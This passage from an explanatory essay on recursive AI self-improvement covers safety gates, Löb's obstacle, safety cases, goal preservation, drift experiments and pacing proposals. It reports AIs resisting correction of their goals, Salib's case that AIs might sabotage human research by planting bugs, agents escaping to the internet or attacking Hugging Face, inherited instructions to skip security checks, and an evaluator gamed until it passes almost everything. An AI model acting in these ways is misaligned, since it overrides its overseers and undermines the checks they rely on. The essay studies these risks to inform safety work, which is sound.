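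The inequality is a textbook result, as Scrivens acknowledges, but applying it to an unlimited series of changes is new. The impossibility theorem covers risks that fall at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1. If the risks fall more slowly but still have a finite sum, as 1/(n ln² n) does, a scoring gate can in principle meet both conditions.

Scrivens also works out what happens over a limited number of steps, which is more relevant to a real laboratory. With a million steps and a total risk budget of 1, δ is one in a million at each step. If unsafe proposals score 0 on average and safe ones score 1, both with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold has to be 4.75. A safe proposal must then score 3.75 standard deviations above the safe average to pass, and only about 87 in a million do. Scrivens compares this with a proof-based gate that accepts half of all safe proposals.

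A budget of 1 is also very loose. If every proposal were unsafe, the gate would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one. With a budget of 0.01, the threshold would rise to 5.61, and the gate would accept about two safe improvements in a million steps.

### How much the theorem rules out

These figures depend heavily on how well the gate separates safe proposals from unsafe ones. The table shows how they change with that separation, measured in standard deviations, for the same million steps and budget of 1. The middle column gives the gate's accuracy on an even mix of safe and unsafe proposals when its threshold is halfway between the averages for the two groups.

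| Separation | Accuracy | Safe changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 52% | fewer than 2 |
| 1 | 69% | 87 |
| 3 | 93% | about 40,000 |
| 5 | 99.4% | about 600,000 |

So the gate in the example is poor, because it is wrong almost a third of the time. A gate with a separation of 5 would accept more improvements than the proof-based gate does in Scrivens's comparison. By the theorem, this gate would still fail eventually, but no laboratory will run infinitely many generations.

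Scrivens measured separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 in three physical control systems, where the proposals were random changes to a controller. A successor that skilled designers had worked on for months might be easier to judge, or harder if they were trying to fool the gate. Whatever the separation, someone would also have to show that δ was one in a million. By the rule of three, this would take about three million unsafe examples, and the gate would have to reject them all.

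Scrivens avoids the theorem with a gate that measures distance. If a system is known to be safe with a margin m, and its behaviour changes by at most L for each unit of change in its parameters, then any change smaller than m/L is safe. For example, if a robot arm stays 10 centimetres from a wall, and each unit of change moves its path by at most 5 centimetres, any change of less than 2 units keeps it off the wall. The gate accepts every change smaller than m/L and rejects all others, so it never accepts an unsafe one.

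This gate also reduces each proposal to a single number and compares it with a threshold. The theorem doesn't apply to it because there are no unsafe systems within that distance, so safe and unsafe proposals don't overlap there. The theorem therefore doesn't show that testing must fail where proof can succeed. A laboratory needs a measurement that separates at least some safe successors from all unsafe ones. Distance from a safe system is one such measurement, but it helps only with small changes.

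The theorem also assumes that proposals are statistically similar from one step to the next, which seems unlikely in a process meant to produce ever more capable systems. Better tests might make unsafe designs easier to spot, or more capable designers might make them look safer. Scrivens extends the theorem to changing proposals, but only if the distance between the safe and unsafe groups is limited and the permitted risk falls faster.

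The theory also treats safety as a property of the parameters alone. But the same model might be harmless in a chat window and dangerous when it controls a laboratory's computers. If a model had to be safe in every possible use to count as safe, hardly any capable model would qualify.

Scrivens tried the distance gate on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and changed only added parameters, about 0.1% of the total. Scrivens counted a change as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its starting value of 16.3. All 50 changes sampled within the permitted distance were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 sampled outside it.

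By the rule of three, 50 successes show only that fewer than about 6% of such changes are unsafe. The claim of zero false acceptances therefore depends on L, which Scrivens estimated from 100 random probes and multiplied by five for safety. If L is wrong, the guarantee fails. For models with up to 17,408 adjustable parameters, Scrivens could calculate a limit on L instead of estimating one.

A laboratory can go further by checking a new system near the edge of the permitted region and starting again from there. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, did this 42 times while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion parameters. The model ended up 234 times as far from its starting point as a single region would have allowed, with no detected violations. Scrivens notes that this tested the method of moving from region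 to region, not whether the definition of "safe" was adequate. A successor trained from scratch would not start near any system that someone had already checked.

### What proof can cover

People sometimes argue that Rice's theorem makes it impossible to prove an AI safe. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property of behaviour, unless every program has it or none does. Suppose a checker could decide, for any program, whether it would ever launch a missile. To find out whether some harmless program P ever finishes, you could write a new program that runs P and then launches a missile. The new program would launch a missile exactly when P finishes, so the checker would also tell you whether P finishes. Alan Turing had already shown that no procedure can do that for every such program.

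But a laboratory doesn't have to judge every possible program. Despite Rice's theorem, it can reject any successor that it cannot prove safe, although it will reject some safe ones too, and it can require its AI to supply a proof with each design. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a single run of a language model, which processes a limited amount of text in a fixed number of steps. Someone could in principle check every input, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of a thousand words, which is too many to check in practice.

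In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a research programme called guaranteed safe AI. It requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect everything else, and a specification of which effects are unacceptable. A verifier then has to prove that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or that the chance of a violation is below a stated limit.

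For an AI that runs a power grid, the world model might consist mostly of equations for the flow of electricity, and the specification might forbid overloading any line. Engineers already know how to write most of this down. They could then have confidence in the AI without understanding how it makes its decisions.

Critics such as Andrew Dickson think the world model is the weak part. Nobody has a model of the human body good enough to prove a new molecule harmless, let alone one of how eight billion people would react to a new technology. Suppose a proof puts the chance of catastrophe below one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits an important danger, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. The true risk is then about one in a thousand, a million times the figure in the proof.

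Supporters can reply that every safety judgement relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets outsiders find the bad ones. Modellers can also be cautious and cover a range of possibilities instead of a single best guess. And a proof could convince a rival who trusts neither the laboratory nor its AI, which private testing could not. These are good arguments for using the method on bounded tasks such as running a power grid. They are weaker for an AI that designs its successor, because the world model would have to cover the effects of inventions that nobody has made yet.

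### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Proofs used to be so laborious that few engineers considered them, but AI has changed this quickly. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a multi-year effort to do the same.

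Nobody has to read 13 million lines to trust the result. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a proof checker is a small program that people have verified, and that it rejects any invalid proof. It doesn't matter if the AI makes things up, because it has to try again until the proof is valid.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a similar project with the company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 widely available software libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

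The libraries come from a Google project that tests software by "fuzzing", which means running a program on many generated inputs to see if it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of the small programs used in these tests. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on the inputs covered, which are all under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

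The guarantee applies only to a mathematical description of a RISC-V chip running Linux, so a fault in a real chip could still cause a crash. It also doesn't show that a library gives the right answers, so a program that decompresses every photograph into the wrong image might pass.

A proof that an AI is safe would be much harder to write. The AI is larger, and "does not take control away from humanity" has no exact definition, unlike "does not crash". Programmers also divide software into parts with known purposes, so a proof can deal with one part at a time. Training produces billions of numbers with no such divisions, and researchers understand only fragments of what they do. A proof about software can rely on the chip's manual for how the chip responds to each instruction, but no manual describes how people will respond to an AI.

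Claude's speed at writing proofs therefore removes an obstacle, but not the main one. Laboratories can still use such proofs to secure the ordinary software around an AI, including the barriers meant to contain it and the program that records its actions. This would help, since software flaws are one way for an AI to escape. But in Anthropic's four incidents, the model had internet access because of a misconfiguration. A proof that assumed the correct configuration would have been valid, and Claude would still have reached the internet.

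### Safety cases and their reviewers

Since laboratories can't prove that a model is safe, they combine many kinds of weaker evidence. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The nuclear and offshore oil industries have used such arguments for decades. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four ways to make a safety case for AI. A developer can argue that the system can't cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would behave well even if it had the chance to do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

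Anthropic published an early attempt, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", as the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

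The August argument has eight main claims. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that harm from the misalignment it knows about is low, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment existed, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, so the argument relies heavily on such misalignment being very unlikely.

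Anthropic gives four reasons to think so: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it trained models adversarially, the way it trained the current ones, and its tests of their alignment. It claims only that each makes the misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely" only if they are fairly independent. If the alignment tests can't detect some kind of misalignment, earlier models may have had it too, and Anthropic's good experience with them would be much weaker evidence.

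METR reviewed this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

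This review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

The best argument for safety is that the models' capabilities are limited, but self-improvement is meant to remove those limits. The argument can therefore hold for one generation and fail for the next, and the evidence for it is already getting weaker. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made poor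 choices about what to measure and which information mattered. Anthropic's strongest models now do too well on its best tests of automated research for those tests to distinguish between them.

Arguments that rely on safeguards have problems too. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic disclosed that a filter against chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap, which the company had not noticed at the time. Someone writing a safety case during those months could have cited the filter in good faith.

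Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" safety cases is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, outsiders often can't tell whether its training made it safer or just taught it to do well on benchmarks. She wants independent investigators to produce much more evidence and publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions.

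Publishing the evidence would also let people judge the evaluators, who might otherwise be too friendly to the companies they examine. But even evaluators with full access can't always tell what the evidence means. After its eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

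Companies usually assess a model when they release it to the public, but by then it may have spent months helping to build its successor. METR (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are a much more promising way to judge the risk from misalignment.

Evaluators have also relied on having time to see what happens once a model is in use, and rapid self-improvement would take that time away. METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report on automated research despite the report's weak evidence, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had by then been in use for some time and nobody had reported that it had automated a key field of research. If a new generation arrived every week, a laboratory would have no such experience to rely on.

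Even good evidence of safety can go out of date when a system changes how it improves itself. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn that such a change may invalidate earlier checks, including those on the procedure for approving later changes. In the studies they surveyed, researchers testing a revised improvement method checked for gains in capability more closely than they checked whether systems still respected their limits.

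## Maintaining it: keeping safety through successive generations

Even excellent evidence that a laboratory's current model is safe would not show that its successors will be. The current model will help design the next one, which will help design another, and each could have new faults as well as inherited ones. Whether later models stay safe depends largely on whether each generation corrects or amplifies the faults it inherits.

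Let xₙ be how far generation n has moved from what people intended, starting from zero. If each generation corrects a share c of the deviation it inherits and adds a new error d, then

xₙ₊₁ = (1 − c)·xₙ + d

and the deviation levels off at d/c. If c is 20%, it never exceeds five times the error of a single generation, however long the process runs. With no correction, errors that all point the same way add up to 100 times d after 100 generations, though errors in random directions partly cancel and typically reach only about ten times d. The worst case is a fault that each generation enlarges. If it grows by 5% a generation, it is about 130 times as large after 100.

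Successive generations of slightly faulty AI systems can stay close to their original aim as long as something keeps correcting them. People do this now, but in full recursive self-improvement the AI systems would have to do it themselves.

### Why an AI might protect its goals

In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave a reason to think AI systems would try to preserve their goals. An agent that pursues a goal judges every option by that goal, including the option of changing it. He imagined an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who wants to rewrite it so that it enjoys burning them. The agent can foresee that its future self would destroy books, which is terrible by its present standards, so it has reason to resist.

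If Omohundro is right, a well-aligned AI would work to keep its successors aligned, but a badly aligned one would protect its goals just as firmly, even from engineers trying to correct them.

Tom Everitt and colleagues worked out in 2016 when the argument holds. Suppose an agent whose goal is to save books can either save 100 of them or rewrite its goal so that it scores 1,000 points for doing nothing. It will rewrite the goal if it scores the future by whatever goal it will have then, but not if it scores the future by its present goal, because doing nothing saves no books. An agent that ignores the possibility of changing its own goal might change it by accident. Everitt and colleagues proved that the ability to self-modify is harmless if the agent scores the future by its present goal and correctly foresees what each modification would do.

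Their agent is perfectly rational, however. In 2020 Jakub Tětek and colleagues studied agents with various imperfections. If an agent merely starts with slightly wrong goals or a slightly wrong picture of the world, self-modification doesn't make the resulting misalignment grow. But if it sometimes fails to choose the best action, the misalignment can grow exponentially, because some of its mistakes are about how to change itself.

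Pu and colleagues describe results like these as conditional, and language models may not meet the conditions. Nobody has found a separate part of a language model that contains its goals. Its goals seem to be mixed with everything else it has learned, so a model that modifies itself only to get better at mathematics could change them too.

### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that wants to preserve its goals still has to decide whether to trust a successor it cannot fully predict. If you could predict every move of a better chess player, you would play just as well yourself. So a less capable AI has to judge a more capable successor by a general argument about how the successor makes decisions.

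*Tiling Agents*, an encyclopedia entry on the problem, uses that name for agents that build similar or slightly better versions of themselves in a repeating pattern. Imagine a parent agent that acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. The natural argument has three steps:

1. The successor acts only when it has proved from T that the action is safe.
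2. Anything that T proves is true.
3. Therefore everything the successor does is safe.

The argument fails at step 2. The parent must prove that step from T as well, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents it. If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves S. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains that this is surprising because it seems harmless to say that a statement is true if we can prove it. If S is the false statement that a certain reactor can never overheat, and T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves that the reactor can never overheat. If T proved the same claim about every statement, it would prove every statement, true or false.

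The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's discovery that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves that S is true if T can prove it, and we add "S is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that T does not prove S, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. So "S is false" contradicts T, which means T already proves S.

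The parent can still approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms. A parent at level ten could approve a successor at level nine, which could approve one at level eight, and so on until no levels were left. But each system could prove less than the one before, which is the opposite of self-improvement. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.

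Logicians have found ways around parts of this problem. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had themselves constructed infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of reasoning power. Weaver suggests letting the successor only propose actions, each with a proof that it is safe, and having the original agent check the proof before acting. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean forbidding changes to certain parts of the code. This is a good arrangement where proofs are available, but for most safety questions they aren't yet.

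*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to three rules about what an agent knows of its own knowledge, which many standard theories of rational agents assume. It offers two alternative logics that avoid the obstacle. An agent can't avoid it just by considering only short proofs, because Critch showed that a version of Löb's theorem also holds for proofs of limited length.

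This obstacle doesn't directly apply to current models, which don't act on proofs. Mathematicians also rely on arithmetic without an absolute proof that it is consistent, and it has worked well so far. The obstacle therefore doesn't rule out a safe line of successors, but perfect logic alone wouldn't solve the problem, since even an ideal reasoner cannot certify a successor equal to itself in the most straightforward way.

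### Goertzel's GOLEM

In 2014 Goertzel proposed GOLEM (Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture), a framework that can be built around many kinds of AI and relies on probabilities instead of proofs. It separates the program that acts in the world from a fixed program that scores possible futures against a goal. Another component searches for better acting programs, and a tester uses the system's records to estimate how well each candidate would serve the goal. GOLEM installs a candidate only if the estimate is favourable. It should also reject any candidate that seems likely to tamper with the fixed parts. The acting program could then become far more intelligent, or change beyond recognition, while the goal stayed the same.

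GOLEM resembles Everitt and colleagues' safe agent because it always judges a proposed change by its present goal. It also avoids the problem posed by Löb's theorem, since the tester doesn't have to prove anything. But Goertzel's argument that GOLEM could preserve its goals is informal, doesn't guarantee that it will, and depends heavily on the tester.

The tester learns from the past, but a more capable program may create situations with no precedent. A long search also tends to favor candidates that the tester overrates. If GOLEM considers 1,000 equally good candidates and the tester's estimates have random errors, the winner will typically look more than three standard deviations better than it is.

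Fixing the goal also preserves any error in it. If people realised after ten generations that they had specified the floor badly, they would need to change the scoring program, and a system that works hard to preserve that program might treat them as a threat. The fixed parts also run on ordinary hardware, which a sufficiently capable acting program might be able to alter.

### Salib's argument that AI might decline

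Perhaps an AI that understood these difficulties would refuse to build a successor at all. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI apply equally to an AI that could create one. (Salib, a law professor, stresses that words such as "fear" are metaphors for how the AI would act.)

He imagines an AI whose makers rewarded it for producing paper clips. During training it learned to value bending metal into the shape of a clip, which isn't quite the same thing. It now trains a more capable successor with the same rewards, and the successor discovers that casting clips in a mould is faster, so it learns to value casting. The successor makes more clips, but from the first AI's point of view it wastes metal that could have been bent. It might even destroy the first AI to get at the metal.

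Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the danger of doing so and to align a successor. Salib considers all six possible orders. He thinks recognising the danger is easiest, because most people can follow the argument and GPT-4 could already explain it. He expects improving AI to be harder, and aligning the result to be hardest. A roughly human-level AI would therefore see the danger before it could align a successor, and would prefer to wait. Salib predicts that if the choice were left to the AIs, progress would plateau for a time around human level, which would give people a chance to solve alignment first.

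Salib adds that AIs might cooperate better than rival laboratories do, for example by showing each other their code. AIs might even sabotage human research by planting bugs or corrupting data. Salib sees this as a benefit, since it might stop people from building something fatal. But AIs that secretly decided how far humans could develop a technology would already control an important part of humanity's future.

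The argument is weaker if the AI doesn't mind who achieves its goal. Salib's metal-bender wants to do the bending itself. If it only wanted the metal bent, a successor with the same goal would be an ally, and he concedes that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a perfectly aligned successor. He expects most goals to refer to the AI itself, because training rewards an AI for what it does rather than for what others do.

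Building a successor might be worth the risk to an AI even if the successor probably won't share its goal. Suppose an AI can achieve 10 units of its goal alone, while a successor could achieve 1,000 but has only a 5% chance of sharing the goal. The successor is worth 50 units on average, so an AI that maximised the expected total would build it. Competition adds to the incentive, since an AI that held back might lose everything to a rival that didn't.

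People's instructions probably matter most in the near term. Claude helps to build its successors because Anthropic asks it to, and a laboratory could retrain or replace a model that refused. An AI with no strong long-term goals would have nothing to protect by refusing. The rise in capabilities since Salib wrote hardly tests his prediction, because humans have been making the decisions.

A small experiment gives some idea of what models do when they can choose whether to keep modifying themselves. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model could draft a new version, test it in conversation, adopt it, or declare itself finished. Across 54 runs, the two Claude models always chose to stop. Claude Opus 4.5 usually stopped after one to three versions, writing that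 further changes without evidence of a problem would be "dishonest". GPT-4o stopped in only 11% of its runs. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue past the usual limit, and it reached 101 rounds of increasingly elaborate instructions.

None of the reported reasons for stopping resembles Salib's. But the choice of model generally mattered more than the task, so developers may be able to train a willingness to stop.

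### Drift over repeated updates

Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts of all six models, even after 100 revisions. That is mildly reassuring, but Stroganov measured the prompts' wording, not the models' behavior, and the models' weights never changed.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to detect drift and stop it. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, 189 tasks, split equally among writing code, solving school mathematics problems and answering questions truthfully. The model revised its answers for up to 20 cycles, using feedback on the previous attempt. A "Goal Drift Index" compared each answer with the original in meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical pattern. The process was supposed to halt if the index passed 0.44 or the model broke all its rules at once.

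Scores rose by 18.3% on code and 16.8% on mathematics, and the model broke no rules on either. On truthfulness, scores rose by only 3.8% and the model broke rules 170 times, most often by making things up. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. The index tended to fall or stay level on 121 tasks and to rise on the other 68.

This suggests that repeated revision is safest where a computer can check the answer, but it is weak evidence about a model's goals. The index measures how much the text has changed, so it counts replacing a wrong answer with a right one as drift. The improvement came from new prompts, without any retraining that could have changed the model's goals. The paper also gives conflicting figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that settled before the limit.

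An experiment that did retrain the model had a much worse result. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) started with two models that refused or safely answered 20 harmful requests. They added a harmless cue to each request, such as the word "Excellent", and trained each model to give the same responses without the cue. Each updated model then generated the training data for its next update.

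On a separate set of 440 harmful requests, Phi-4's compliance rate rose from 26% to 94% and Qwen3's from 31% to 97%. Nobody had shown either model a harmful answer to imitate. The cue "Do not help with my request" had no such effect, so retraining alone did not cause the increase. Even a simulated user who praised the model for refusing raised Qwen3's compliance rate to as much as 64%.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues think the cue slightly changes the first few words of a response, which is where a model's safety training has most of its effect. Each update builds that small change into the model, and the next update starts from the changed model. This looks like the amplifying case, in which each generation enlarges the fault it inherits. The models did as well as before on mathematics and on following instructions, so a gate that checked only those abilities would have let every update through.

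These results come from the most harmful stage of training that still produced coherent text, so they show how severe the drift can get rather than how severe it usually is. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause the drift, but specially selected ones did. The effect increased steadily with model size across six versions of Qwen3, which suggests it may be worse in larger models.

Engineers can reduce this kind of damage. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that the training examples that would change a model's weights the most do most of the harm to its safety. Leaving them out preserved much more of the safety training and reduced performance only slightly. Corrections can also accumulate. Pu and colleagues describe a system that adopts an update only if the model becomes safer while remaining helpful on legitimate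 requests. Four models each went through one to three such rounds and became more resistant to attack.

Models also change between ordinary releases, even when people control the whole process. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 8% more often against newer GPT models and 10% more often against newer Claude models, though Claude remained the least harmful family. Attacks succeeded less often against newer models in two other families. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), honesty lost weight relative to other values in four of six model families, while safety gained weight in four. The companies may have wanted some of these changes, but outsiders can't tell which without a record of what the companies intended.

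A successor can also inherit a fault from outside its weights. Pu and colleagues describe an agent that improved both a coding agent and its own method for doing so. When researchers gave it a contaminated set of tests, it added a standing instruction to skip a security check on websites. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code, even after further rounds on clean tests. In another case, an AI system and its evaluator developed together with no fixed reference point, until one of the evaluator's measures passed almost everything.

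### How few generations anyone has observed

Even the longest runs in Pu and colleagues' comparison of self-improving systems are short. One agent edited itself 15 times, another project followed agents for 20 or 40 rounds, and a system that retrained its own model went through two cycles. The longest run was 100 rounds of searching for better agent programs, but many of those rounds would not count as new generations in the sense that matters here.

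If a process ran for 20 generations without a failure, the rule of three would show only that the risk of failure per generation was probably below about 15%. Even this estimate assumes the generations are alike, but in RSI each generation is supposed to be more capable than the last. The experiments can reveal ways that safety erodes, but they are far too short to show that it lasts.

### Losing control without a rebellion

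Humanity could fall below the safe floor even if every AI system kept following its instructions. In the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose influence over their future without any AI rebelling.

One argument is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers who are willing to obey. Votes and laws matter too, but people also have leverage because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to fight. As AI takes over the work, institutions depend on people less, and people lose that leverage.

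Each step in replacing people with AI could look sensible. A company that kept human managers would lose business to one that replaced them, and a government that kept slow human officials might fall behind its rivals. The effects would reinforce each other. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and a government that lived off taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters. AI systems would produce more of the news and culture that shape what people want.

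Selection among the AI systems could have a similar effect. Suppose 1% of them put slightly more resources into expansion and slightly fewer into people's needs, and their numbers grow by 10% a generation relative to the rest. They would be the majority after about 48 generations, even if every system copied its goals perfectly.

One reply is that people with loyal, highly capable AI advisers would see this coming and could vote to tax the machines or make sure that everyone owned a share of them. Owners have power without working, and pensioners have plenty of influence in many democracies. This is a good answer if people act early. It is less convincing later, because property and votes give people power only while institutions respect them, and a company's AI would presumably be loyal to the company.

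Countries that live off oil provide some evidence for both sides. Several of their governments can ignore their citizens because they hardly need to tax them. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. That suggests good institutions can survive when a government depends less on its people's work, at least if the institutions are in place beforehand. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to run the country, so its example doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if the government didn't need its people's work at all.

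Others may object that the process is too slow to matter if superintelligence arrives within a few years. That is a reason to address other risks first, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. A laboratory that had solved alignment would still need to find out how its successor models were affecting the rest of society, and it couldn't learn this by testing models individually.

### Making the floor permanent

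One way to prevent slow erosion is to build institutions whose aims don't change over time. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AGI would make this possible for the first time. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by AGI and let it defend itself, it could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

People have always had to pass their values on to new people, who change them. An AGI institution could instead store copies of a complete digital mind in many places and use error correction to keep them exact. When it faced a new kind of decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original and ask it what to do. It could also let many systems with different experiences vote. If each of three systems judges wrongly 1% of the time, and they err independently, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

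Voting removes random errors but not errors that all the systems share. A fresh copy of the original might also not understand a decision that arose a thousand generations later. Forethought suggests briefing several copies in different ways and letting them discuss the decision, which would help as long as somebody could explain it to them. A very cautious institution could go further and forbid any line of thought that might change its values, even if that ended progress in philosophy.

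All of this assumes that people first learn how to align AGI. Forethought thinks that they could with enough time and effort, and that such an institution could then probably eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. Forethought does not claim that anyone will build such an institution.

The same methods would work for almost any values. They could preserve democracy or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, but also compulsory reverence for one religion or the rule of a small group. A dominant institution would need to watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building a rival, and that surveillance would be just as useful to a tyranny. People living under a bad permanent order would have lost control over their future, so trying to make the floor permanent could breach it.

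The danger is smaller if people make very little permanent. Germany's constitution protects human dignity and democratic government from any amendment but leaves most other matters open to change. An institution that guarded the safe floor could similarly enforce a short list of prohibitions and leave everything else to the people living at the time. It would still have to interpret the list in circumstances its writers had not imagined. People would want some way to overrule a bad interpretation, but anyone with the power to do that could also use it to abolish the floor.

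## Slowing self-improvement to gain time

Nobody has yet worked out how to keep a self-improving AI above the safe floor, and fast self-improvement leaves little time to find out. One remedy is pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026).

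*The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes. He compares pacing to not fitting the car with a rocket engine that would take it from 65 miles an hour to 10,000, at least until somebody can turn the engine off.

### What the extra time is for

Slowing self-improvement gives people time to do more testing and alignment work for each gain in capability. Suppose a laboratory's safety researchers need six months to understand a model that is twice as capable as the last one. They keep up if capabilities double every six months, but if capabilities double every three months, they fall another three months behind with each doubling.

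A slowdown also helps only if researchers have something useful to do with the time. Amodei thinks one would have made little sense in 2023, when people were already proposing it, because the models then could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, which is why he expects so much from an extra year or two. By the same reasoning, researchers would eventually learn less from models that never changed, but they don't seem close to that point yet.

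In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that progress had sped up since the summer, which he attributes mainly to AI's part in building AI. The other was the July incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. The attack did little damage, but Amodei argues that a more capable group with similar misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own, so he wants every leading company to act as if the July incident had happened to it.

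His forecast of six to twelve months is only a guess. But the two reasons support each other, because faster progress leaves less time to fix a fault before it becomes dangerous.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, which Anthropic has begun to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for American legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full RSI.

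### Waiting periods

The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a model with significantly greater capabilities. During that time, the company could not use the model to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

During a waiting period, the company can continue its research with its previous model, so the wait has little effect when progress is slow. A 60-day wait leaves researchers with a model about 80% as capable as the newest one if capabilities double every six months, but only a quarter as capable if they double every month. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's comparison of the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor from running out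 of control. The comparison is a good one because, in the growth equation, a fixed delay between building a model and using it for research prevents capabilities from doubling infinitely many times in a finite time, however large r is.

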